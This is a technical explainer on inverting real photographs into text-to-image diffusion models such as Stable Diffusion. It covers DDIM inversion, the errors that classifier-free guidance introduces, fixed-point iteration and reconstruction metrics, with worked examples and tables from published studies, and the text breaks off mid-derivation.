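# Inverting real images into text-conditioned diffusion models: methods, failures and what they show about a model's concepts

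## How text-conditioned diffusion models make images, and what it means to invert one

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt and an array of random numbers into a picture. The model starts with the random numbers, which look like television static, and removes a little noise at a time until an image remains. Researchers usually study such models using Stable Diffusion, whose weights became public in 2022.

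Inversion starts with an existing picture, such as a photograph of a cat beside a mirror, and looks for the inputs from which the model would produce it. These may be the random numbers, the numerical form of the prompt, or both. Most people want them for editing. With the inputs in hand, a user can change "cat" to "tiger" and run the model again, hoping to get the same room with a different animal in it. Some researchers also use inversion to study the model itself, reasoning that it must "know" something about a picture it can reproduce. Whether that follows depends on how generation and inversion work.

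### Adding noise and learning to predict it

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling images in a controlled way. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used a fixed schedule of T = 1,000 noise levels. A single formula gives the noisy version of an image at any level t:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

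Here z_0 is the clean image (in Stable Diffusion, a compressed form of it), and ε is an array of the same size whose entries are drawn independently from the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) uses this notation, while Ho and colleagues write the same quantity with a bar over the α.

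The noise schedule in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' public description of the model, gives α_500 ≈ 0.28. Halfway through, the noisy array is therefore about 0.53 times the image plus 0.85 times the noise. At t = 1,000, the image's multiplier has dropped to about 0.07, so a little of the image remains.

The network receives z_t, the level t and a numerical form c of the caption, and returns an estimate of the noise. Training minimises the average squared error of that noise prediction:

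$$\mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\;\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|_2^2$$

One training step takes a captioned image, picks a noise level at random, draws random noise and mixes it into the image at that level. It then adjusts the weights θ to move the network's estimate of the noise closer to the noise that was added. The correct answer is always available because the training program added the noise itself. The loss is an average over images, noise draws and noise levels, and it has no term requiring that some starting noise lead back to a particular photograph.

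A noise prediction is also a guess at the clean image. Solving the first formula for z_0, with the prediction in place of the true noise, gives

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

At high noise levels this guess is vague, since many different images could have produced the same noisy image. It sharpens as the noise goes down.

### The autoencoder and the text encoder

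Running all this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) put the training time for the strongest pixel-based models at 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor, and noted that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people barely perceive. They therefore compressed the images first with an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. An encoder E shrinks an image x to a smaller array, and a decoder D expands the array into an image again, so that D(E(x)) ≈ x. They trained this pair once, then trained the diffusion model only on the compressed arrays.

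In Stable Diffusion v1, the encoder reduces an image's height and width by a factor of 8 and outputs 4 channels. It turns a 512 × 512 colour image, which has 786,432 numbers, into an image latent z_0 of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many. The starting noise z_T has the same shape as z_0.

The model processes the text separately, in stages that Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) describe in *An Image is Worth One Word*. A tokeniser splits the prompt into words and word fragments and replaces each with its index in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table then supplies one learned word vector for each index. Finally, a transformer processes these vectors together to produce the prompt embedding c, in which the contribution of "bank" can differ between "river bank" and "bank loan". Some inversion methods alter the word vectors that go into the text encoder and others alter the prompt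 embedding that comes out, but papers tend to call both "the text embedding". Stable Diffusion's developers used an existing text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and left it unchanged.

The prompt embedding enters the noise-predicting network through cross-attention layers. At each position in the image, each layer scores how well the local features match each vector of the prompt embedding, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from the vectors in those proportions. The same encoder turns an empty prompt into the null embedding, written ∅.

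### From starting noise to image latent

The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds a little fresh noise after every denoising step, so the same starting noise leads to a different picture each time. Song and colleagues showed that one can take the very same trained network and leave the fresh noise out. Their sampler, DDIM (for denoising diffusion implicit model), goes from one level to the next by

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

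This is the noising formula with estimates in place of the true clean latent and noise. The sampler estimates the clean latent, then adds back the noise the network has just predicted, at the slightly lower level t − 1. After the last step, the decoder turns z_0 into pixels.

The sampler does not have to visit all 1,000 levels. It can follow a shorter list of, say, 50, using the next level on the list in place of t − 1. Song and colleagues measured speed-ups of 10 to 50 times at good image quality. They also found that the same starting noise gives images with similar large-scale features whether the list is short or long. For a given prompt, then, z_T largely determines the layout of the picture.

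Determinism is the important property for inversion. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (Yang, Cheung and Ma, 2025) describes the older sampler, in the ideal case, as a random mapping whose output is independent of its starting point, while DDIM always maps the same starting noise to the same result. It makes sense to ask which starting noise belongs to a given picture only if the sampler is deterministic. With the random sampler, one would also have to recover the fresh noise added at every step.

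### Classifier-free guidance

Sampled as described so far, text-to-image models follow their prompts rather loosely. The standard cure is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replaced the condition with an empty token at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it; for the later Stable Diffusion v1 checkpoints the developers dropped 10% of the captions. At each sampling step the network then runs twice, and the sampler uses

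$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

in place of the plain prediction. The guidance scale w is a setting the user chooses. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect and at w = 1 the formula reduces to the plain prompt prediction. Above 1 it extrapolates. Suppose that for one entry of the latent the null prediction is 0.20 and the prompt prediction 0.30. At w = 7.5, the value in CompVis' example code, the sampler uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far outside both. Multiplied out, the formula gives the prompt prediction a weight of 7.5 and the null prediction a weight of −6.5, so the null embedding has almost as much leverage over the picture as the prompt does. (Ho and Salimans count from a different zero: their strength is w − 1.)

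If both predictions were exact, the bracket would be proportional to the gradient of log p(c | z_t), the log-probability of the caption given the latent. Overshooting with a larger w would then push harder towards latents from which the caption is easy to guess. Ho and Salimans note that real networks' predictions are only approximate, and that the bracket is generally not the gradient of any classifier.

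They measured the trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at 128 pixels and with 256 sampling steps. FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better, and it rises when the generated images lose variety. The Inception score is high when a classifier confidently recognises what each image shows.

| Guidance scale w | FID | Inception score |
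|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both numbers. Strong guidance makes each image more recognisable, but the set as a whole becomes less varied and less like the real one, and Ho and Salimans noticed that the colours become saturated. Light guidance also helps with text prompts. On captions from the COCO dataset, a scale of 1.5 improved the FID of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63. Users who set w to 7.5 get less varied images that match their prompts more closely, and most seem happy with that. The training loss contains only single predictions, but an inversion method has to cope with the extrapolated mixture that guidance produces.

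### Inversion as a problem with a known output

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, a survey of the field, give a definition that fits any generator. Let F be a trained model that maps an input z to an image. Given an image x_0, find

$$z^* = \arg\min_z\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(z),\, x_0\big)$$

where the loss L measures how far apart two images are. The output is known and so is F, which anyone with the weights can compute. The input is unknown, and there is no formula that delivers it.

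Researchers first studied inversion for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that makes an image in a single pass. Chen and colleagues trace that work back to 2016. Inversion became pressing for diffusion models because Prompt-to-Prompt, a method for editing a picture by rewording its prompt, worked only on pictures the model had generated. The user already had the starting noise for those pictures, but not for a photograph.

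Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, describe inversion for text-guided models as finding a starting noise that reproduces the photograph when combined with its prompt, while preserving the model's editing abilities. These goals can conflict, because an input that reproduces the photograph perfectly may give poor results with a new prompt.

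A procedure that takes less computation is sometimes also called inversion: adding random noise to the photograph and letting the model denoise it. Gal and colleagues call this naive inversion and observe that it tends to change the image's content considerably. This happens because the noise is drawn at random, and nothing in the sampling process makes denoising from that draw reproduce the original photograph.

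The input to a text-conditioned model has several parts, and methods differ in which of them they solve for.

| Unknown | Held fixed | What the result should reproduce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise z_T | Weights, prompt and null embeddings | One image | DDIM inversion, which runs the sampler backwards |
| Null embedding ∅ | Weights, prompt embedding, a starting noise found beforehand | One image | Null-text inversion |
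| Prompt embedding c | Weights | One image | Direct optimisation of the embedding |
| One word vector | Weights, all other word vectors | A subject or style shared by 3 to 5 images | Textual inversion, which learns a pseudo-word |
| The weights θ | The wording of the prompts | A subject shared by a few images | DreamBooth |

Gal and colleagues distinguish methods that invert an image from their own, which inverts a concept. Their method learns a word vector that goes into a prompt with fresh starting noise, so it produces new pictures of the same object rather than a copy of one photograph. DreamBooth aims for the same result by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a handful of pictures until a rare word stands for the subject. Calling this "inversion" stretches the term, because the result is a different model. Mokady and colleagues object to fine-tuning for single-image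 editing because each image needs its own copy of the whole network and the extra training damages what the network had already learned. They also object that freely optimising the text input produces vectors that match no existing words, which makes it harder to edit the image by rewording the prompt. Optimising the null embedding avoids these problems and is still popular. For example, *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (2026) describes solving for a separate null embedding at every sampling step.

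The unknowns also differ in size. The starting noise has 16,384 numbers, the word vector that Gal and colleagues learn has 1,280, and the model they use has about 1.4 billion weights.

### How close is the copy?

Reconstruction error is the distance between an original image and the copy made by inverting it and then sampling from the result. Three measures of this error are common, and they can disagree.

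Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between corresponding pixel values. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE) and puts it on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)$$

for pixel values between 0 and 255. Higher is better, and 6 decibels more means that the typical error has halved. Because PSNR squares the differences, it punishes a few large errors more than many small ones. A copy that is off by 10 at every pixel and a copy that is off by 100 at one pixel in ten have the same mean absolute error, 10, but PSNRs of about 28 and 18.

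Both measures compare images pixel by pixel, unlike people. Shifting the blades of grass in a lawn by one pixel worsens both scores, though no viewer would notice. Rombach and colleagues also criticise PSNR for this, writing that in their experience it favours a blurred image over one with crisp detail slightly out of place. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the internal activations that the two images produce in a network trained on visual recognition. A lower score means the images are more similar. LPIPS tracks human judgement more closely, but its values are hard to interpret in terms of pixels.

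Whatever the measure, the autoencoder limits how closely the copy can match the photograph. Most methods for latent diffusion models encode the photograph x as a latent, E(x), and then try to recover that latent. Even if they succeed completely, the decoder returns D(E(x)), which is not x. CompVis lists the "lossy" autoencoder among the model's limitations, and Rombach and colleagues measured the loss. Their autoencoder with the same compression as Stable Diffusion v1, a factor of 8 with 4 channels, reached an average PSNR of 24.19 on ImageNet validation images, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 16 on the 255-point scale. The PSNR was 27.53 with a factor of 4 and 32.47 with a factor of 2. They warn that reconstruction can become a bottleneck in tasks that need pixel-level accuracy.

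A search over latents, scored directly on the decoded pixels, might beat this limit slightly by finding a latent that decodes to something closer to the photograph than D(E(x)). But for a method that aims at E(x), a PSNR of 24 decibels against the original may mean a flawless inversion or a mediocre inversion of an image that compresses well, because the autoencoder's scores varied between images with a standard deviation of about 4 decibels. Mokady and colleagues therefore plot the autoencoder's own reconstruction next to the results of the inversion methods, and the gap between the two shows how much of the error comes from the inversion.

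## DDIM inversion: running the sampler backwards

DDIM inversion estimates a photograph's starting noise by running the deterministic sampler backwards from the image latent, with the same weights and prompt embedding. Song and colleagues proposed it in 2020 along with the sampler and tried it on very small images. Dhariwal and Nichol wrote out the reversed step in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) and used it to blend real photographs. They inverted two pictures, mixed the two arrays of noise in varying proportions and sampled from the mixtures. The method needs no training and takes about as much computation as generating one picture.

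### Solving the step for the noisier latent

Substituting the estimate of the clean latent into the DDIM sampling step and collecting terms gives

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\; z_t + \Big(\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\Big)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

An inversion step starts with z_{t−1} and has to find z_t. Solving for z_t gives

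$$z_t = a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c), \qquad a_t = \sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}, \quad b_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t} - a_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}$$

The noise schedule determines a_t and b_t. But z_t appears on both sides of the equation, because computing it requires a noise prediction that itself takes z_t as input. We can't isolate z_t algebraically because ε_θ is a large neural network.

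DDIM inversion breaks the circle by feeding in the latent it already has:

$$z_t \approx a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,c)$$

DDIM inversion assumes that neighbouring latents are so similar that the network predicts nearly the same noise for both. In Stable Diffusion, it starts with the photograph encoded as z_0, a caption encoded as c, and a list of, say, 50 noise levels. Beginning at the lowest level, each step runs the network once on the current latent, then combines the latent and the prediction using the two coefficients to get the latent at the next level up. After 50 network calls, the result is an estimate of z_T, which usually still carries a faint trace of the picture. One can check the estimate by running the ordinary sampler from it down the same list and comparing the outcome with the photograph.

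Authors differ on whether to label the network's input with its own noise level (t − 1) or with the level of the missing latent it replaces (t). *DCI* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the practical step with the cleaner label, t − 1. *Learning Single Index Models with Diffusion Priors* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out both options, in terms of the estimated clean image, and identifies the noisier label with the naive inversion commonly used for image editing. The choice of label can change the result a good deal.

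### A worked example with one number

Suppose an "image" is a single number and the training data are standard normal. The noisy value x is then also standard normal at every noise level. The best noise prediction is √(1−α) · x, so one can do all the arithmetic by hand. Take one very coarse step from α = 0.5, where signal and noise are equally strong, to α = 0.9.

Starting from a noisy value x, the predicted noise is 0.707x and the estimated clean number is also 0.707x. The sampling step therefore returns

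$$\sqrt{0.9}\times 0.707x + \sqrt{0.1}\times 0.707x = 0.894x$$

Sampling multiplies by 0.894, so running it backwards from x = 1 should give 1/0.894 = 1.118. With a real network the multiplier is unknown, so DDIM inversion can't divide by it. Instead it uses a = 0.745 and b = 0.471, and predicts the noise from the starting value, x = 1. The prediction is 0.707, whereas the correct value of 1.118 would have given 0.791. The result is therefore too small, at 0.745 + 0.471 × 0.707 = 1.079. Sampling from 1.079 returns 0.965, which is 3.5% below the original number.

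This calculation used the noisier label. With the cleaner label, the predicted noise is only √0.1 = 0.316, the inverse is 0.894, and the round trip gives 0.800.

### Sampling as following a curve

To see why shorter steps help, it is convenient to change units. Let u = z/√α be the latent rescaled so that the image keeps its full strength, and let s = √((1−α)/α) be the ratio of noise to signal. In Stable Diffusion v1, s falls during sampling from between 14 and 15 to nearly 0. In these units, as Song and colleagues pointed out, the DDIM step is very simple:

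$$u_{t-1} = u_t + (s_{t-1} - s_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The new position is the old position plus a step length times a slope. This is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve an ordinary differential equation (ODE). An ODE gives the slope of a curve at every point, and here it is du/ds = ε_θ. If the network is reasonably smooth, exactly one curve passes through each point, so every image latent belongs to one starting noise. If the sampler could follow the curve perfectly, inversion would mean following it in the other direction. Dhariwal and Nichol accordingly derive their reversed step "in the limit of small steps".

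Euler's method replaces the curve with short straight lines. The sampler moves along each line using the slope at its noisy end. Inversion starts each step with only the clean end available, so it uses the slope there. The error of one step is the step length times the difference between the two slopes. Halving the step length roughly halves both factors, which cuts the error per step to about a quarter, but doubles the number of steps, so the total error falls by about half. This is the discretisation error of DDIM inversion, and it would remain even if the network predicted noise perfectly.

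The table shows the effect in the one-number example. It splits the step from 0.5 to 0.9 into several shorter ones, spaced so that each sampling step multiplies the number by the same factor.

| Steps | Sampling alone, from 1 | Round trip, cleaner label | Round trip, noisier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8944 | 0.8000 | 0.9648 |
| 2 | 0.9472 | 0.8972 | 0.9915 |
| 10 | 0.9893 | 0.9787 | 0.9997 |
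| 50 | 0.9979 | 0.9957 | 1.0000 |

For these data the exact curve leaves x unchanged, so perfect sampling would return 1 every time. The sampler's own error shrinks along with the round-trip error. With the cleaner label, doubling the steps about halves the loss, consistent with the argument. The noisier label does much better, but this example overstates its advantage. Because x is constant along the exact curve, using the cleaner value in place of the noisier one adds almost no error as long as the label is right. The latents of photographs do change along the curve, so one should not expect errors this small from Stable Diffusion.

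When a model generates in only a few steps, the slopes at the two ends of a step can be very different. *BiFM* (2026) says DDIM inversion is unreliable for few-step editing because of this growing gap between neighbouring noise predictions. *GENIE* (2022) introduced a higher-order solver that follows the curve more closely without taking more steps, by also accounting for how the slope changes. It reconstructed photographs of churches more accurately than DDIM with the same number of network calls.

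### How errors add up over 50 steps

An error at one step also affects the next, because the network then receives a slightly wrong latent. *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses this for DDIM sampling, and the same reasoning applies to inversion. Each step multiplies the existing error by some factor and adds a new error. If each of 50 steps adds 0.01 in the same direction, the total is 0.5 when the factor is 1, 2.1 when it is 1.05, and only 0.18 when it is 0.95, since early errors then fade. Small differences in how sensitive the network is to its input can thus matter more than the size of the individual errors.

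Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Matters*, derive a bound on the whole round trip for flow models, a newer family whose samplers also take Euler steps:

$$\|x_{\text{copy}} - x_0\| \;\le\; 2\,\frac{C}{L}\,\big(e^{LT}-1\big)\,h$$

Here h is the longest step, T is the length of the path, C measures how sharply the path bends, and L is the largest factor by which a small change in the latent can change the slope. The bound is proportional to h, consistent with the halving argument above, but grows exponentially with L. With T = 1, raising L from 1 to 5 raises (e^{LT} − 1)/L from 1.7 to about 29. This is a worst-case bound, and actual errors are usually far smaller.

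L depends on the prompt, which seems to be the more useful finding. Zhan and colleagues inverted images with coarse, detailed and very detailed captions, and estimated L each time by probing the network with small changes. More precise captions went with a lower L and a lower reconstruction error. Inverting a photograph with a vague caption may therefore produce a worse copy, even when the same caption is used for reconstruction.

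Errors also depend on where the steps fall. Sun, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep Rescheduling in Diffusion Inversion*, split the extra error of a long step into the difference between neighbouring noise predictions and a coefficient that depends only on the schedule. The coefficient is large near the clean image, drops quickly, and rises again towards pure noise. They moved the 50 steps so that the shorter ones fell where the coefficient was large. On 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO, with Stable Diffusion v1.5, this improved DDIM inversion modestly, raising PSNR by 0.14 decibels and lowering LPIPS by about 3%, with no extra computation per image. Their calculation assumes that neighbouring predictions differ by about the same amount everywhere, which they acknowledge may not hold.

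Small errors in the starting noise may also grow into large reconstruction errors. *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Zhang and colleagues that mapping noise to images with an ODE is inherently unstable in high dimensions. If so, an inversion has to be very accurate to reproduce the image well.

### Repeating the update

There is another way to reduce the error, which keeps the steps as long as they are. The approximate inverse is closer to the correct noisier latent than the cleaner latent was, so one can feed it back into the network, predict the noise again and recompute. In the one-number example the update is

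$$x_{\text{new}} = 0.745 + 0.471\times 0.707\; x_{\text{old}} = 0.745 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,x_{\text{old}}$$

Starting from 1, the first pass gives 1.079, which is ordinary DDIM inversion. Further passes give 1.105, 1.114 and 1.117, approaching the exact inverse, 1.118. Each pass multiplies the error by one third, so it falls from 0.118 to 0.039, 0.013 and then 0.004. After three passes, the round trip returns 0.996 instead of 1.

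Mathematicians call this fixed-point iteration because the update leaves the solution unchanged. It inverts the sampler that the user will run, including its coarse steps. Solving the ODE exactly would give 1 in this example, but sampling from 1 in a single step returns 0.894. Starting from 1.118 reproduces the original faithfully, but only with the same list of noise levels.

The iteration also needs the noisier label at every pass. With the cleaner label it converges faster, but to 0.876, from which the sampler returns 0.783, a worse result than with no extra passes. *One Inverse Step is a Convex Program* (Verbii, 2026) makes the same point in general terms, that with the wrong label the iteration converges to a latent other than the one the sampler would map to z_{t−1}.

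The iteration converges if the update is not too sensitive to its input. If a small change in the old value changes the new value by k times as much, each pass multiplies the error by k, so the error shrinks toward zero when k is between −1 and 1. In the example, k is 1/3. For a latent with 16,384 numbers, k becomes b_t times the network's sensitivity to its input, and the condition must hold in every direction.

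Verbii calculates how large k can become if the network is an ideal noise predictor. The upper limit is

$$1 - \frac{s_{t-1}}{s_t}$$

which depends only on the two noise-to-signal ratios and not on the images. For the step in the example, s goes from 1 to 1/3, so the limit is 2/3. The actual k is half of that, because the noisy value leaves the clean one uncertain, which weakens the response. Between neighbouring levels of the standard 1,000-level schedule the limit never exceeds 0.326. Longer steps bring it closer to 1, and it reached 0.971 for some of the schedules and step lengths that Verbii examined. Verbii also proves that for an ideal predictor the equation has exactly one solution, whatever the data.

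Even then the iteration can fail when k falls below −1, which can happen if a noisy latent is compatible with very different clean images. Each update then overshoots by more than the last. Damping fixes this by moving only part of the way to the new value. If k is −1.5, the plain iteration diverges, but averaging the old and new values changes the factor to −0.25, so the error shrinks by a factor of 4 per pass. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) damps the update by taking smaller moves once the mismatch between the two sides of the equation stops falling. Li and colleagues treat the mismatch as a loss and reduce it by gradient descent, usually in no more than 10 rounds.

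Trained networks are not ideal predictors. Verbii measured the sensitivity of models of small everyday images and of celebrity faces, and found that it exceeded the ideal ceiling in all 45 settings, by factors of 1.26 to 4.66. In a step as long as the example's, a factor of 1.5 could push k from 2/3 to 1, and damping does not help when k is above 1. The guarantee for ideal predictors therefore does not automatically apply to trained networks, and the risk lies in long steps.

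### Measured round trips without guidance

Song and colleagues measured the round-trip error on the CIFAR-10 test images, which are 32 × 32 pixel photographs. Their model worked directly on pixels and took no prompt, so neither an autoencoder nor guidance affected the result. They used the same number of steps in both directions and reported the mean squared error with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The last two columns convert these errors into more familiar units.

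| Steps each way | Mean squared error | Equivalent PSNR | Typical error out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.014 | 18.5 dB | 30 |
| 20 | 0.0065 | 21.9 dB | 21 |
| 50 | 0.0023 | 26.4 dB | 12 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 30.5 dB | 8 |
| 200 | 0.0004 | 34.0 dB | 5 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 40 dB | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 40 dB | 3 |

More steps clearly help, but more slowly than the theory of small steps suggests. Doubling the steps from 100 to 200 cut the typical error by about a third and not by half. Perhaps the noise prediction changes so quickly in places that even 200 steps are too coarse for the halving rule. (The last two rows look identical because Song and colleagues rounded to four decimals.)

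Dhariwal and Nichol reconstructed 256 × 256 photographs from ImageNet and judged the results by eye. With 250 steps, they found the reconstructions reasonable but with some noisy artefacts. The reconstructions were much better when they reversed only the first 249 steps.

Users of Stable Diffusion rarely wait for 250 steps, and 50 is common. In *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used 50 steps and a guidance scale of 1 for both inversion and sampling. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, DDIM inversion reached a PSNR of 29.7 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.33 on about 2,300 COCO images. That PSNR is well above the 24 decibels that Rombach and colleagues' autoencoder averaged on ImageNet, which is a reason not to compare PSNRs from papers that used different images and set-ups. The LPIPS is less impressive than the PSNR. In the paper's examples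 from a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, DDIM inversion lost facial features in a dark picture and left artefacts in a group photograph.

The same experiments test repeated updates, using Stable Diffusion XL and about 4,500 photographs from the NOCAPS dataset.

| Method | Network calls for inversion | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 50 | 31.19 | 0.314 |
| 1 extra pass per step | 100 | 33.06 | 0.225 |
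| 2 extra passes | 150 | 33.44 | 0.208 |
| 3 extra passes | 200 | 33.66 | 0.199 |
| 4 extra passes | 250 | 33.61 | 0.201 |
| Chen and colleagues' estimator | 50 | 33.48 | 0.205 |

Three extra passes cut the typical pixel error by about a quarter, far less than the factor of 27 that three passes achieve in the one-number example. Part of the remaining error surely comes from the autoencoder. But the fourth pass made the copies slightly worse, and the best number of passes varied between pictures. A second extra pass fixed the copy of one photograph and spoiled the copy of another. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the iteration may not be converging reliably, and Verbii's measurements of oversensitive networks also suggest this.

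Chen and colleagues' own estimator avoids the extra passes by using the clean latent z_0, which is known during inversion but which ordinary DDIM inversion ignores. Given z_0 and z_{t−1}, the only unknown needed to compute the noisier latent is the error in the network's estimate of z_0, and they assume that it equals the error at the preceding step. They then feed the resulting latent into the network once. This used a quarter of the network calls and gave nearly the same quality as three extra passes.

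These results all depend on leaving guidance off. Dhariwal and Nichol's reconstructions were almost perfect without it, but only roughly resembled the originals when they steered the sampler with a separate image classifier (an older form of guidance) at a strength of 2.5.

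## Why classifier-free guidance breaks naive inversion

DDIM inversion reconstructs images reasonably well without classifier-free guidance. But editing with Stable Diffusion needs guidance, usually at w = 7.5, because a reworded prompt has too little effect without it, and at that setting the reconstructions are very poor.

Classifier-free guidance breaks naive inversion in two ways. Usually the user inverts the photograph at a guidance scale of w = 1 and samples at w = 7.5, so the inversion reverses a different sampling process from the one used. Using the high scale in both directions removes this mismatch, but guidance then magnifies the small error that DDIM inversion makes at every step. Mokady and colleagues described both problems when they introduced null-text inversion, and later papers tend to stress one or the other.

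### Inverting at 1 and sampling at 7.5

Call the difference between the prompt prediction and the null prediction the gap:

$$d(z_t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

The guided prediction is the prompt prediction plus (w − 1) times the gap. Suppose that inversion at w = 1 has found the noisier latent z_t exactly, with no approximation error. An unguided sampling step would return to the correct cleaner latent. The guided step lands elsewhere. In the rescaled units u and s of the previous section it gives

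$$u^{\text{copy}}_{t-1} = u_{t-1} - (s_t - s_{t-1})\,(w-1)\,d(z_t)$$

At w = 7.5, every step adds 6.5 times the gap, multiplied by the step length. In *SimInversion*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2024) also show that, for any pair of scales, the error of a step is proportional to the difference between the sampling and inversion scales, and is zero when they are equal.

After one such step, the network receives a latent that the inversion never visited, so the remaining predictions are off as well. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2024) draw this in *Noise Map Guidance* as two paths that leave the same starting noise and drift apart. Taking more steps does not bring the paths together, because each push is smaller but the step lengths still add up to the same total.

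This drift also spoils edits. Many editing programs run two sampling processes side by side from the inverted noise. One uses the original caption to rebuild the photograph, while the other uses the new caption and takes layout information from the first. Errors in the rebuilt photograph can therefore carry over into the edited one.

Qian and colleagues measured how much of the damage comes from the mismatch. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 50 steps on PIE-Bench, a set of 700 images with captions and requested edits. They kept the edit at w = 7.5 and varied only the scales used to invert and rebuild the original, then compared the parts of the picture that the edit should have left unchanged. Structure distance compares layouts using a vision network's features, and lower is better.

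| Scale for inversion | Scale for rebuilding | Background PSNR | Structure distance (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 17.87 | 69.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 24.93 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.89 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 25.75 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 24.88 | 20.5 |

Rebuilding at a guidance scale of 1 instead of 7.5 gains almost 8 decibels, which cuts the typical pixel error by about 60%. The differences among the matched settings are small by comparison. The scores are for edited pictures, not pure round trips, but every row used the same editing method, so the mismatch in guidance must account for most of the loss.

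The problem persists in newer models. *Consistent-Inversion* (Lu, Guo and Guo, 2026) describes a mismatch between the inversion and editing paths in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and proposes a correction.

### The same high scale in both directions

The obvious response is to invert at 7.5 as well. If every step were solved exactly, this would work, since inversion and sampling would use the same formula. But DDIM inversion predicts the noise from z_{t−1} and not from z_t. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CFG++*, write out the resulting error in the guided prediction:

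$$\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},\varnothing)\big] + w\,\big[d(z_t) - d(z_{t-1})\big]$$

Both predictions here use the same noise-level label. The first bracket is the ordinary error of unconditional DDIM inversion. The second is how much the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions changes from one latent to the other, and guidance multiplies this change by w.

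When inversion and sampling use the same guidance scale w, guidance adds error only if the gap between the prompt and null predictions changes from one latent to the next. If the gap were constant, inversion would add w times that gap and sampling would subtract the same amount, however large w was. In the earlier example, the null prediction is 0.20, the prompt prediction is 0.30 and the guided prediction is 0.95. If these values hold at both z_{t−1} and z_t, the error is zero. If the prompt prediction rises to 0.32 at z_t while the null prediction stays the same, the error is 0.02 without guidance. With guidance, the prediction rises from 0.95 to 1.10, an error of 0.15. If the scales differ, even a constant gap causes error. Inverting with the prompt prediction alone and sampling with guidance would give predictions of 0.30 and 0.95, a difference of 0.65.

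Research on faster sampling provides independent evidence that guidance makes predictions change faster along the path. *DPM-Solver++* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier high-order solvers working with noise predictions became unstable at large guidance scales and made worse images than plain DDIM. These solvers extrapolate from how the prediction has been changing, so magnifying that change would destabilize them.

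If high guidance magnifies the error, it might seem that w = 1 is the safest choice. It often isn't the best one. Qian and colleagues write x_c for the change in the prompt prediction over a step and x_∅ for the change in the null prediction. The error at scale w then has length

$$\delta(w) = \big\| x_\varnothing + w\,(x_c - x_\varnothing) \big\|$$

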